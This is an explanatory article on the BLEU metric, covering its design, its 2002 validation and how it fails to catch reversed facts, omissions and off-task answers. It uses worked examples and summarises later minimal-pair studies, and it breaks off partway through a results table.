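# Why BLEU misses task completion and logical reversal in generated text, and how manual evaluation can fill the gap

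## What is BLEU, and what was it built to measure?

BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", is an automatic score from 0 to 100 for machine-generated text. A program compares a system's output with one or more references, which are model answers usually written by people, and counts the short runs of words they share. An output that matches a reference word for word gets 100, and one that shares no words with any reference gets 0. Researchers at IBM designed BLEU for machine translation in 2002, and others have since applied it to summaries, chatbot replies, image captions and computer code.

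A BLEU score costs almost nothing to compute and is the same every time. But no one reads the output, and the calculation uses neither the user's instruction nor the source text. A good score therefore doesn't show whether the output did what the user asked or whether its statements are true. Checking that requires human readers, and BLEU was designed to work without them.

### Why anyone wanted an automatic score

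Before 2002, evaluating a translation system meant recruiting people to judge its output. *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies* (White, O'Connell and O'Mara, 1994) describes one of the larger efforts, which the US government's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) ran to track the translation research it funded. The organisers began in 1992 with panels of professional translators, but gave that up because too few experts could spare a week or more and the panels had trouble reaching a consensus. By January 1994 they were using thirty literate English speakers instead. Each worked through a book of translated passages in one day, and together they made 23,060 judgments, an average of 769 each.

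Most of those judgments concerned adequacy and fluency, two qualities that evaluators still use. Adequacy is how much of the information in a professional translation appears in the output, and the readers checked it fragment by fragment. Fluency is whether a sentence reads like good English. The readers judged fluency without seeing the professional translation, so they could not tell whether the content was accurate, and a sentence could be rated fluent even if everything it said was false.

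Eight years later, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM described the developer's side of the problem in *BLEU*. Developers changed their translation systems daily and needed to know which changes to keep, but human evaluation could take weeks or months, so promising ideas were left waiting to be tested. The group proposed an automatic stand-in for human judges (hence "understudy") when quick or frequent checks were needed. They assumed that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one. They then had to define "close" in a way a program could compute, while allowing for the fact that two good translators rarely choose the same words.

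### Building the score

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, so "the cat" is a 2-gram and "the cat is" is a 3-gram. BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Plain precision can give a useless output a perfect score. Papineni and colleagues show this with an output that repeats "the" seven times and two references, "The cat is on the mat" and "There is a cat on the mat". Every word of the output occurs in a reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU corrects this by clipping each n-gram's count to the highest number of times it occurs in any single reference. "The" occurs twice in one reference and once in the other, so the clipped precision is 2/7.

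Their more realistic example has two English versions of one Chinese sentence. The good one begins "It is a guide to action which ensures that the military" and goes on to say that it always obeys the party's commands. The bad one reads "It is to insure the troops forever hearing the activity guidebook that party direct". Three human translations serve as references. The paper gives the clipped precisions for one and two words, and the same counting yields the other two rows:

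| Sequence length | Good output | Bad output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 17/18 | 8/14 |
| 2 words | 10/17 | 1/13 |
| 3 words | 7/16 | 0/12 |
| 4 words | 4/15 | 0/11 |

In the top row, the good output loses only one point, because none of the three translators used the word "obeys".

Precision falls quickly as the sequences get longer, roughly exponentially in the translations the IBM group examined. The single-word precision would therefore dominate an ordinary average, so BLEU uses the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions. Halving any one of them lowers the score by 16%.

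Precision alone can give very short outputs high scores. The two-word output "of the" has perfect precision against the same references, 2/2 for words and 1/1 for pairs. Recall, the share of the reference that the output recovers, would usually correct this, but with several references it rewards an output for combining the translators' alternative wordings. If three translators write "I always do", "I invariably do" and "I perpetually do", the output with the best recall is "I always invariably perpetually do". BLEU instead uses a brevity penalty, which lowers the score when the outputs are shorter than the references. Papineni (2002) writes in a companion paper, *Machine Translation Evaluation*, that the penalty "prevents cheating". Overlong outputs need no separate penalty because their surplus words already lower precision.

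The whole formula is:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - r/c}\right)$$

Here $p_n$ is the clipped precision for sequences of n words, and the exponential of the averaged logarithms is their geometric mean, as before. $c$ is the total length of the outputs, and $r$ is the total length of the references, counting only the reference closest in length to each output. The penalty reduces the score to about 89% of its value when outputs are 10% shorter than the references, and to 37% when they are half as long. For "of the", whose closest reference has 16 words, the factor is below one in a thousand. The good output above has 18 words, as does one of its references, so it receives no penalty and scores 50.5.

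The IBM paper reports BLEU scores from 0 to 1. *Out of the BLEU* (2022), a study of metrics for generated code, notes that multiplying them by 100 is a later practice.

### Why the counts come from a whole corpus

The bad output scores exactly 0 because it has no matching three-word sequence, and a single zero makes the whole product 0. Decent sentences can also score 0. *Out of the BLEU* gives the example of a seven-token output in which only the fourth token is wrong. Every four-token sequence includes that token, so none of them match and the score is 0.

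Papineni and colleagues accepted this because they meant BLEU to score a whole test set, not single sentences. The program pools the counts, dividing the total clipped matches across all sentences by the total n-grams in the outputs. It also computes the brevity penalty on total lengths, since a sentence-by-sentence penalty would heavily penalize short sentences for being a word or two off. Pooling gives a different number from averaging. If the good and bad outputs above made up a two-sentence test set, the average of their scores would be 25.2. The pooled precisions are 25/32, 11/30, 7/28 and 4/26, which give a score of 30.4 after a slight brevity penalty. In a test set of reasonable size, some sentence will contain a four-word match, so the pooled score won't be zero.

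Pooling is also meant to even out accidents of wording. The BLEU paper acknowledges that a system producing the fluent phrase "East Asian economy" scores badly if every reference happens to say "economy of East Asia". It argues that such accidents should affect all systems alike, and so cancel out when one compares systems over many sentences and several translators' styles. This is reasonable for systems that work in similar ways, but less so for a system that habitually rewords, which would lose a little on every sentence however large the test set.

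People score single sentences with BLEU anyway, and for that they need smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small positive amount. In *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*, Chen and Cherry (2014) tested seven methods. All seven improved agreement with human rankings of individual sentences, though that agreement was low to begin with. One common method counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. An appendix to *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025), a paper on multilingual translation benchmarks, identifies this method, exponential smoothing, as the default in SacreBLEU, a widely used BLEU program. It raises the bad output's score from 0 to 7.0, even though the translation is unchanged.

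*A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) introduced SacreBLEU because people leave several BLEU settings unreported, including smoothing. It found that different ways of splitting text into words changed one system's score by as much as 1.8 points. The number of references matters more. The same English–Finnish output scored 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two. A BLEU score is meaningful only when compared with another score computed with the same references and settings.

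### The 2002 human study

To find out whether the number tracked human opinion, Papineni and colleagues collected five English translations of about 500 Chinese sentences from 40 news stories. Three came from commercial translation programs. The other two came from people: H1, who was a native speaker of neither language, and H2, a native speaker of English. The paper calls all five "systems". Against two professional reference translations they scored as follows:

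| "System" | BLEU |
|---|---|
| S1 (machine) | 5.27 |
| S2 (machine) | 8.29 |
| S3 (machine) | 9.30 |
| H1 (human) | 19.34 |
| H2 (human) | 25.71 |

A competent human translator scored 26 out of 100, and 34.68 when the number of references was raised to four, so a BLEU score is not the percentage of sentences translated correctly. "BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" divided the test set into 20 blocks of 25 sentences and found that every gap between neighbouring systems in the ranking was statistically significant, even the one-point gap between S2 and S3. The ranking also stayed the same when each story was scored against a single reference picked at random from the four.

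The researchers then drew 50 of the Chinese sentences at random and paired each with each of its five translations, for 250 pairs in total. Twenty judges, none of them a professional translator, rated each translation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Ten were native English speakers (the monolingual group), and ten were native Chinese speakers who had lived in the United States for some years (the bilingual group).

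Both groups ranked the machines in the same order as BLEU did, but they differed on the human translators. The monolingual judges rated H2 clearly above H1, while the bilingual judges rated the two without a significant difference. "BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation" suggests that the bilingual judges may have paid more attention to adequacy than to fluency, and so been more lenient about H1's non-native English. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the monolingual group and 0.96 for the bilingual group.

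Those figures are very high, but they rest on only five data points, three low ones for machines and two high ones for humans. With any measure that can distinguish 2002 translation programs from human translators, the points will fall close to a straight line. Even a dummy variable, set to 0 for each machine and 1 for each person, correlates at 0.95 with the five BLEU scores. BLEU did better than that because it also got the order right within each group.

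The more important limit is that the monolingual judges rated only readability and fluency. BLEU's best result, the 0.99 correlation, is therefore agreement with people who were not assessing whether the translations were accurate. The designers also chose to count sequences of up to four words because that length correlated best with this group's ratings, though three and five did about as well. They argued that the score covers both adequacy and fluency, since matching single words reflect adequacy and longer matches reflect fluency. But a matching word is only weak evidence of a matching meaning, and no judge in the study was asked to look for translations that used the right words but got the meaning wrong.

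None of this contradicts what the authors claimed. They wrote in a footnote that "BLEU only needs to match human judgment when averaged over a test corpus", and that scores for individual sentences will often differ from human judgments. They built BLEU to compare translation systems over hundreds of sentences, and later correlation studies have mostly tested it in that role.

### From translation to everything else

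The paper suggests at the end that BLEU could be adapted to summarization and similar tasks, and researchers later did so. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao, 2020) lists document summaries, image captions and human–machine conversation among its uses. But *CIDEr* (2014), which proposed a rival metric for captions, observed that long matches are rare in a single sentence and that BLEU compares individual sentences poorly.

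BLEU is still widely used despite these misgivings. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) analysed 3,334 text-generation papers from 2020 to 2025. BLEU appeared in 81.5% of the translation papers, was the most frequent automatic metric in the dialogue papers, and was common in the summarization papers. In a hand-checked sample of 50 papers, only about 12% of the mentions of BLEU were accompanied by the quality it was supposed to measure. Papers that did name a quality disagreed, with one naming coherence, another relevance, and a third retention of content.

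### Task, content and correctness

The five "systems" that BLEU was tested on in 2002 all attempted to translate, so the only question was how well they did it. A general-purpose language model gets a different instruction each time, and it may answer a different question, refuse, or return the input unchanged. Its output has to be judged on three separate questions, and it can pass any two and fail the third.

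*Task* covers whether the output does what was asked at all. *Content* covers whether it contains the required information and nothing unsupported. *Correctness* covers whether its statements match the source, including their direction (who did what to whom, whether a figure rose or fell, whether something is or is not the case).

Suppose a French notice says that a clinic has stopped its evening appointments and kept its morning ones, and the task is to translate it into English. An output that repeats the French fails on task. "The clinic still offers morning appointments" is English and true, but it omits half the notice, so it fails on content. "The clinic has stopped morning appointments and kept evening ones" does the task and covers both points but gets each of them backwards, so it fails on correctness. This kind of error, which turns a statement into its opposite, is called a logical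 reversal. BLEU has trouble with it because the reversed sentence shares nearly all its words with a correct translation.

A false statement is also an unsupported one, so content errors and correctness errors need to be separated. A workable rule is to count an error under correctness if the output gets a point in the source wrong, and under content if it adds a point that isn't in the source. Translation teachers already make much the same distinction. A grading grid from Transius, a translation research centre at the University of Geneva, has separate entries for unjustified omission, unjustified addition and opposite meaning.

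Adequacy comes closest to measuring content. In the definition that Celikyilmaz and colleagues quote, it is how much of the source's meaning the translation also expresses, so a sentence that omits a fact can get the same grade as one that inverts it. How much either error matters depends on the reader's purpose. *A Task-Oriented Evaluation Metric for Machine Translation* (White and Taylor, 1998) ranks the uses of translated text by how much error would probably be acceptable, from discarding irrelevant documents, where a rough translation is enough, to publication, where it is not. Someone sorting documents by topic may never notice that the clinic's hours are reversed, but a patient will.

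Fluency falls outside all three questions but is still worth grading separately, because a sentence can be grammatical and yet wrong, as *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form for documenting human evaluations, notes. The labels also need written definitions wherever they are used. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) cites earlier findings that two experiments reporting on "fluency" may not have measured the same thing. "Correctness" is at least as ambiguous.

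## How does BLEU score a reversed fact, a missing answer and a correct paraphrase?

Suppose a doctor asks a language model for the main finding of a clinical trial in one sentence, and the reference is "The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke in older patients". Here are four possible outputs and their BLEU scores, ignoring capital letters and punctuation:

| Output | Verdict | Precisions for 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
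|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did reduce the risk of stroke in older patients | Fails on correctness: finding reversed | 11/11, 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 | 0.913 | 74.3 |
| The drug did not reduce the risk of stroke | Fails on content: patient group missing | 9/9, 8/8, 7/7, 6/6 | 0.717 | 71.7 |
| Please consult the doctor about the risk of stroke in older patients | Fails on task: no finding given | 8/12, 6/11, 5/10, 4/9 | 1 | 53.3 |
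| Stroke risk among elderly patients was not lowered by the drug | Correct | 6/11, 1/10, 0/9, 0/8 | 0.913 | 0 |

The reversed finding gets the highest score and the only correct answer gets the lowest.

The reversal scores so well because precision covers only the words in the output, so the missing "not" isn't counted, and the other eleven words all match. Only the one pair, two three-word sequences and three four-word sequences that contain "did reduce" fail to match. The brevity penalty lowers the score by another 9% because the output is one word short. Leaving out "the" before "risk" instead gives the same counts and the same 74.3, although "did not reduce risk of stroke" is correct.

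The score of 74.3 depends on some stilted wording. A writer making this mistake would more naturally write "The drug reduced the risk", which scores 57.9. Current systems also don't typically drop a "not". Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues (2026) found in *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* that six open models almost always kept negative sentences negative when translating them. The example shows how much the error lowers a BLEU score, not how often the error occurs.

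Every sequence matches in the output that stops after "stroke", so its score equals the brevity penalty, which depends on how many words are missing, regardless of their meaning. The fragment "the risk of stroke in older patients" makes no claim but still scores 49.0. The advice to consult a doctor ends with the same seven words, which account for nearly all of its score of 53.3. Any output that repeats the topic of the question can match parts of the reference this way without answering the question.

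The correct paraphrase shares six words with the reference but only one two-word sequence, "the drug", and no three-word sequence. NLTK, a common Python toolkit, therefore gives it a score of 0 by default. The default smoothing in sacreBLEU's *bleu.py* raises the score to 9.0, still far below the other three. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek, 2026) includes a shorter example with the same problem, in which "The weather is cold today" and "It is freezing today" share two words but no two-word sequence.

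A trivial word choice can determine whether a paraphrase scores zero. In an example from Google Cloud's *The BLEU translation quality metric*, the reference describes NASA's Opportunity rover battling "a massive dust storm on Mars". The output "A NASA rover is fighting a massive storm on Mars" scores 27, and "The Opportunity rover is combating a big sandstorm on Mars" scores 0. The first output's only four-token match with the reference is "storm on Mars" plus the full stop. The second would have had the same match if it had said "storm" instead of "sandstorm".

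### What the published guides make of these scores

The same Google page has a table for interpreting BLEU scores. The right-hand column below adds the four stroke outputs:

| BLEU | Google's description | Stroke output in this band |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | Almost useless | The correct paraphrase |
| 10–19 | Hard to get the gist | |
| 20–29 | Gist clear, but significant grammatical errors | |
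| 30–40 | Understandable to good | |
| 40–50 | High quality | |
| 50–60 | Very high quality, adequate and fluent | The advice to consult a doctor |
| Over 60 | Quality often better than human | The reversed finding; the finding without its patient group |

This comparison is unfair to Google, which calls the bands a "rough guideline" and explains that BLEU is meant for a whole corpus and performs poorly on individual sentences. Google also warns that dropping a word like "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. But people look up the scores of single outputs in tables like this one, and the warning is easy to miss.

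The bands are also questionable for whole test sets. The two human translators in the 2002 IBM study scored 19.34 and 25.71 against two references, so by Google's descriptions one translator's work would be hard to follow and the other's significantly ungrammatical. Lavie's 2010 tutorial, *Evaluating the Output of Machine Translation Systems*, has an earlier, coarser scale in which scores over 30 generally mean understandable translations and scores over 50 mean good and fluent ones. Lavie also cautions that BLEU scores are not fully comparable across languages, or even across test sets in the same language, which makes any fixed scale doubtful. Microsoft's *Custom Translator for beginners* gives only one band, 40 to 60, for a high-quality translation.

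### What one wrong word costs

The stroke scores follow from a simple rule. Take an output of L words that is identical to its only reference except that one word has been replaced by a word the reference doesn't contain. If the wrong word has at least three words on either side, it belongs to one single-word sequence, two pairs, three three-word sequences and four four-word sequences. In general it spoils n of the L − n + 1 sequences of length n, so

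$$p_n = 1 - \frac{n}{L-n+1}$$

The lengths are equal, so there is no brevity penalty. Multiplying the four precisions and cancelling terms gives

$$\text{BLEU} = 100\left(\frac{(L-5)(L-7)}{L(L-2)}\right)^{1/4}$$

| Length of output (words) | BLEU with one word wrong |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65.8 |
| 20 | 85.8 |
| 40 | 93.4 |
| 100 | 97.4 |
| 400 | 99.4 |

For long outputs, the error lowers the score by roughly 250/L points, where L is the length in words, so doubling the length halves the loss. At seven words the formula gives a score of 0, as in the example from *Out of the BLEU* where only the middle token was wrong.

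BLEU's penalty for replacing a word does not depend on the meaning of either word. In the stroke sentence, changing "reduce" to "lower" keeps the meaning and changing it to "increase" reverses the finding, but both outputs score 73.5. Position has a small effect, because a word near the edge of a sentence belongs to fewer long word sequences. Replacing "older", the second-to-last word, with either "elderly" or "younger" gives 82.7.

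Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, attribute this weakness to n-gram metrics weighting all parts of a text equally, even when a few words carry most of the meaning. In their example, "I am writing my paper in Vancouver" shares most of its words and word pairs with the same sentence with "not" added. Because the sentence is so short, the added word disrupts enough of the longer sequences to lower the BLEU score to 59.5 out of 100. That drop is noticeable, but reversing one conclusion in a 400-word summary lowers the score by only about half a point.

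All these figures assume that the rest of the output matches the reference. Real outputs differ from their references in many places, and a reversal can lower the score even less when the wrong word replaces one that was already unmatched. In the correct paraphrase above, "lowered" matches nothing in the reference, so changing it to "raised" leaves the score unchanged, with or without smoothing.

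### How a test set hides the error

Averaging over a corpus, the usual answer to complaints about single sentences, reduces the effect of accidents of wording but also makes rare factual errors harder to see in the score. BLEU pools its counts across all sentences. If 100 sentences of 20 words each match their references, except that five have a word in the middle that reverses the meaning, the errors affect 5 of 2,000 words, 10 of 1,900 pairs, 15 of 1,800 three-word sequences and 20 of 1,700 four-word sequences. The precisions are 0.9975, 0.9947, 0.9917 and 0.9882, and the score is 99.3.

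A system that reverses the meaning of one sentence in 20 scores 99.3 instead of 100. If it reverses half its sentences it scores 93.0, and if it reverses all of them it scores 85.8. A system that reverses none but uses a synonym that isn't in the reference in six sentences out of 100 scores 99.2, so it ranks below the system with five reversed sentences per 100.

A BLEU difference of 0.7 would draw little attention, because splitting the text into words differently can change a score by more than that. According to *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024), even a two-point BLEU difference between systems agrees with human judgment only about 77% of the time. A developer who saw the score drop from 99.3 to 98.6 would reasonably attribute it to noise, and couldn't tell from the score that the share of false sentences had doubled.

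### Reordered words and swapped roles

BLEU takes word order into account only through the sequences that match. An output can therefore be cut between any two adjacent words that aren't a matching pair, and the pieces rearranged, without lowering its score. *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) calculates how many orders this allows. Its example is a real system's translation about a prisoner named Orejuela, which begins "Appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". The translation has 18 tokens, counting punctuation marks, and ten matching pairs, so it divides into eight blocks. Some are single words, such as "when" and "taken", and the longest are "to the American plane" and "to Miami, Florida". Any order of these blocks keeps every match and may add one by chance, so it scores at least as well as the original.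 An output with k tokens and b matching pairs has (k − b)! such orders, in this case 8! or 40,320. One of them begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm". For some outputs of a leading system in a 2005 evaluation, the number of orders exceeded 10<sup>73</sup>.

The more closely an output matches its reference, the fewer ways it can be shuffled without lowering its score. An output identical to its reference is a single matching block, so it has only one order. The reversed stroke finding has two blocks, and swapping them gives "reduce the risk of stroke in older patients the drug did", which also scores 74.3. The correct paraphrase has only one matching pair of words and can be shuffled into more than 3.6 million orders without lowering its score. *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators* (Kané, Kocyigit et al., 2019) lists high scores for unintelligible text among BLEU's main failures,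 along with high scores for opposite meanings and low scores for equivalent ones. According to the paper, the simplest implementations ignore word order. Standard BLEU does give a lower score when a shuffle breaks up matching sequences, so scrambled text scores well only if the breaks fall between those sequences.

Callison-Burch and his co-authors also used four references for the Orejuela sentence to assemble nonsense that has as many matches of every length as the real translation. Part of it reads "was being led to the calm as he was would take carry him". Adding references is the standard remedy when BLEU penalises paraphrases, but it also supplies more fragments that can be combined into nonsense. The words "when" and "taken" match none of the references, so replacing them with other unmatched words, such as "black" and "helicopters", would not change the score.

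Few systems produce scrambled text like this today, but the same arithmetic applies to fluent sentences. If the reference is "The court ruled that the bank must repay the customer in full by June", an output that swaps the parties, so that the customer must repay the bank, scores 58.3. All 14 words still match, as do 11 of the 13 pairs of adjacent words. An output that keeps the roles right but replaces "the bank" with "the lender" and "the customer" with "the client" scores 53.3, five points lower than the reversed version.

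Swapping the parties in a sentence can also leave its BLEU score unchanged. "The bank will refund the customer before June" and "The customer will refund the bank before June" each share five words and two word pairs with that reference, and have no matches longer than two words, so they contribute identical counts to a corpus score. The words around "the bank" and "the customer" don't match the reference, so exchanging the two phrases changes who pays whom without changing anything BLEU measures. The problem isn't limited to invented sentences. *Beyond BLEU* (Ranum, Fish and colleagues, 2026) found that on pairs with high word overlap, BLEU scored true paraphrases above altered meanings only 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

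### When people and BLEU disagreed about whole systems

Constructed examples prove only what is possible, so Callison-Burch and his co-authors also looked for cases where BLEU had misjudged real systems. In the 2005 machine translation evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, the Arabic–English entry that human judges ranked first had only the sixth-highest BLEU score.

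Two judges graded each sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy and fluency. Across all seven plotted entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in average adequacy (R² = 0.14). Excluding the misranked entry raised that figure to 87%, and raised the figure for fluency from 0.2% to 74%.

Two outputs from the evaluation show how this can happen. The reference says that Iran had announced its foreign minister, Kharazi, "would boycott the conference". The entry that people ranked first says "will not attend the conference", which is correct but shares only "the conference" with the reference phrase. Another entry, which BLEU ranked second, garbles the sentence and never mentions the boycott. The garbled version has more matching words (27 against 24) and word pairs (20 against 19), the same number of three-word matches, and fewer four-word matches (10 against 12), so BLEU would give the two similar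 scores. The judges gave the garbled version 3 and 2 for adequacy and the correct one 5 and 4.

The misranked entry came from a company called Linear B. Callison-Burch's *Linear B System Description for the 2005 NIST MT Evaluation Exercise* describes how people who knew no Arabic edited the machine's output or chose among its suggested phrases. NIST noted in its official results that the entry was not directly comparable with the others, because these people knew about events after the cut-off date for training data. That is a good reason not to declare Linear B the winner, but it doesn't explain the sixth place, since knowing more about the news should have helped with both rankings. More likely, the editors' wording moved away from the references as they improved the text. The other six entries were statistical systems trained on the same parallel texts, and most had been tuned to raise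 their BLEU scores.

A second comparison used only fully automatic systems, to check whether the disagreement went beyond human editing. It included Systran, a commercial program based on hand-written rules, and two statistical systems trained on Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings. One statistical system was trained on all the data and the other on only 1/64 of it, an amount chosen so that its BLEU score would be close to Systran's but still higher. Three judges graded 300 French sentences translated by each system, and their grades showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated Systran. The test sentences also came from Europarl, so the statistical systems had probably learned some of the references' characteristic phrasing, an advantage Systran did not have.

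Despite these results, Callison-Burch and colleagues still considered BLEU suitable for tracking broad changes to a single system, comparing systems that work in similar ways, and tuning a system's settings. They advised against using it to compare very different systems, to look for improvements in qualities it models poorly, or to monitor improvements that occur rarely in a test set. Reversed facts fall under the last two warnings. For some research projects, they thought a focused manual evaluation might be better, and they suggested re-examining earlier work that had been dismissed because it failed to raise BLEU.

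## What happens when metrics are tested on reversed and altered meanings?

The worked examples above show what BLEU can get wrong. Researchers use minimal pairs to measure how often this happens. They take an output, change one thing in it, and score both versions against the same reference, so any change in the score must come from the edit. A metric that tracked meaning would give a lower score when the edit made the output worse, with a larger drop for a reversed claim than for a typing error, and the score would barely change when the edit affected only the wording. Most studies check only whether the score drops after a harmful edit, because this is the easiest to count.

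### Does the score fall at all?

For *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) collected 1,000 sentences of 15 to 25 words in ten languages. Each had a human translation into English, used as the reference, and a machine translation, which the group repaired if it was poor. They edited the machine translations in 35 ways, checked the edits by hand, and graded most of them as minor, major or critical. A metric gets a pair right only if it scores the translation higher before the edit than after it, so a tie doesn't count. The table gives the percentage of pairs that BLEU and COMET, a neural metric trained on human ratings, got right.

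| Edit | Severity | BLEU | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word repeated | Minor | 93.2 | 99.1 |
| Prepositional phrase removed | Major | 79.2 | 95.5 |
| Word replaced by its antonym | Critical | 65.4 | 97.0 |
| Statement negated | Critical | 91.3 | 99.4 |
| Name replaced | Critical | 90.5 | 98.8 |
| Number replaced | Critical | 89.0 | 80.4 |
| All edits | | 78.7 | 94.8 |

BLEU did much better on negation than on antonyms, though both reverse the statement, probably because negating a sentence usually adds a word ("didn't recommend" for "recommended"). An extra unmatched word lowers precision whatever it means. An antonym leaves the length unchanged, and if it replaces a word that already didn't match the reference, the score stays the same. Names and numbers have few synonyms, so the original usually matches the reference and replacing it lowers the score. The 91.3% is therefore weak evidence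 that BLEU detects negation, especially since BLEU caught a pointlessly repeated last word slightly more often.

A very small drop in score can count as a success in this test. In one pair, the machine translation reads "Last month, a presidential committee recommended the resignation of the former CEP" and continues "as part of measures to push the country toward new elections". The reference begins "Last month a presidential commission recommended the prior CEP's resignation" and ends "as part of a package of measures to move the country towards new elections". With capitals and punctuation removed, the machine translation scores 22.8, and the negated version, in which the committee "didn't recommend" the resignation, scores 21.8. The drop would be larger, but the extra word brings the output up to the reference's length and so removes the brevity penalty.

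Changing "toward" to "towards" in the original machine translation leaves the meaning the same but raises the score by 14 points, to 36.6, because "the country towards new elections" now matches as a block. Reversing what the committee did lowers the score by only one point.

### When the correct version uses different words

DEMETR compares each damaged translation with the translation it came from. A harder test compares it with a correct translation in different words, which is closer to the choice a developer faces when two systems phrase things differently. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) includes many such tests in a set of 36,476 examples covering 146 language pairs and 68 kinds of error. Earlier sets of this type tested negation, reversed sentiment and swapped numbers, but only for a few widely used languages.

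In one example, the reference is "I hated every bit of school!" The correct candidate replaces "hated" with "loathed", and the wrong one replaces it with "loved". BLEU gives both candidates a score of 53.7.

Amrhein and colleagues summarise the results with a version of Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{right choices} - \text{wrong choices}}{\text{right choices} + \text{wrong choices}}$$

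Ties count as wrong choices, so a metric that could never tell the two candidates apart would get −1, not 0. The share of right choices is (1 + τ)/2, which gives these figures for BLEU and for the average of the 24 metrics in the comparison:

| Kind of error | BLEU's τ | BLEU, right choices | Average metric, right choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 0.435 | 72% | 86% |
| Mistranslation | −0.297 | 35% | 68% |
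| Real-world knowledge, including antonyms | −0.768 | 12% | 64% |

Omissions were the easiest of the three for BLEU, since a shorter output usually has fewer matches and a heavier brevity penalty. BLEU still failed on more than a quarter of them. Removing words that don't match the reference raises precision, which can outweigh the penalty.

In the last row, BLEU scored the correct sentence higher in 12% of cases. Many of the other 88% were probably ties, like the one between "loathed" and "loved", but in some pairs BLEU scored the wrong sentence higher. One reference reads "Michael Jackson, Prince and Madonna were, however, influences on the album". A wrong candidate that only changes "Madonna" to "Garza" scores 70.2. A correct candidate, which says that the record "was influenced by Madonna, Prince, and Michael Jackson though", has no three-word match with the reference and scores 0.

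BLEU ranked last of the 24 metrics on the set's overall score, which gives most weight to additions, omissions and mistranslations. Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2023) ran the test on the next year's metrics in a follow-up paper, also called *ACES*. They found no clear winner, and some metrics had changed much more than others since 2022. They again advised developers to rely less on overlap with the reference and pay more attention to the source.

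These results also make it hard to give a single figure for how well BLEU handles antonyms. BLEU was right 65% of the time when the alternative was the unedited machine translation, but 12% of the time in a mixed category where the alternative was often a deliberate rewording.

### Is the fall large enough?

COMET ranked the original above the negated version in 99.4% of pairs, which suggests that neural metrics have solved the problem. Koch, Aßenmacher and Heumann (2022), in *Pre-trained language models evaluating themselves*, came to the opposite conclusion by looking at how far the scores fell. They took news texts from the CNN/Daily Mail collection, used each text as its own reference, and negated its sentences with a software tool. They expected a sharp drop. On a scale where the original text marks the upper limit of 100, the average scores after negation were:

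| Metric | Average score after negation |
|---|---|
| NUBIA | 65 |
| BLEURT | 77 |
| BLEU, BERTScore, MoverScore and Mark-Evaluate | 81 to 86 |

All of these except BLEU use neural language models, and NUBIA and BLEURT are trained to evaluate text. The authors concluded that no metric behaved appropriately on negation. BLEU's result is close to what its formula predicts, since a 20-word sentence with one wrong word still scores 85.8.

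The results for the other metrics are less certain. The metrics' scales aren't comparable, so a BLEURT score of 77 may represent a larger penalty than a BLEU score of 81. Koch and colleagues collected no human ratings, and they acknowledge that it is unclear how far a score should fall. The developers of the negation tool called it experimental, and it may have negated only one part of a long news sentence. NUBIA and Mark-Evaluate ran on only 50 texts because they were slow, while the others ran on 2,000.

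The same experiment showed a weakness in NUBIA and BLEURT that BLEU doesn't share. When the researchers swapped words until the order was essentially random, NUBIA and BLEURT scores stayed above 40, while BLEU fell almost to zero.

Karpinska and colleagues had a way around the problem of different scales. For each edit, they divided the fall in the score by the fall that the same metric gives for an empty output:

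$$z = \frac{\text{score of original} - \text{score of edited version}}{\text{score of original} - \text{score of empty output}}$$

Depending on the neural metric, a wrong number lowered the score by between 0.4% and 7% as much as an empty output did. Repeating the last word four times, an obvious glitch, lowered it by between 9% and 72% as much. The two studies are compatible, because a neural metric can score the negated sentence below the original almost every time and still deduct less for a false statement than for a repeated word. When someone averages the scores, a system with a few false statements can therefore rank above one with a few harmless glitches.

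### Harmless edits and the Classical Chinese study

Neither study systematically checked whether metrics tolerate harmless edits. Quinjica, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?*, tested both harmful and harmless edits. Classical Chinese is a demanding case because it is extremely terse and often omits subjects and objects, so good translations of the same sentence can look very different. The references were James Legge's nineteenth-century translations, and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, produced the outputs.

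Three specialists first read several language models' translations of 150 passages and listed eight kinds of error that could mislead a scholar. The team then used rules and GPT-4o-mini to create minimal pairs for each kind of error and for three kinds of acceptable variation, and two of the authors vetted the pairs. The paper reports 1,031 error pairs and 334 acceptable variations, and says the team kept only pairs that clearly showed the intended change. According to its vetting table, however, the 1,031 error pairs include 208 that both annotators rejected and 823 that both accepted, and the 334 variations include 69 rejected pairs and 265 accepted ones.

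For each pair, the researchers subtracted the edited version's score from the original's, so that a positive difference means the score fell. They standardised the differences within each metric and used a statistical model to estimate the average for each kind of edit, allowing for the fact that several pairs came from the same passage. BLEU's estimates, in standard deviations, were:

| Edit | Error or acceptable | BLEU |
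|---|---|---|
| Output in modern Chinese instead of English | Error | +0.88 |
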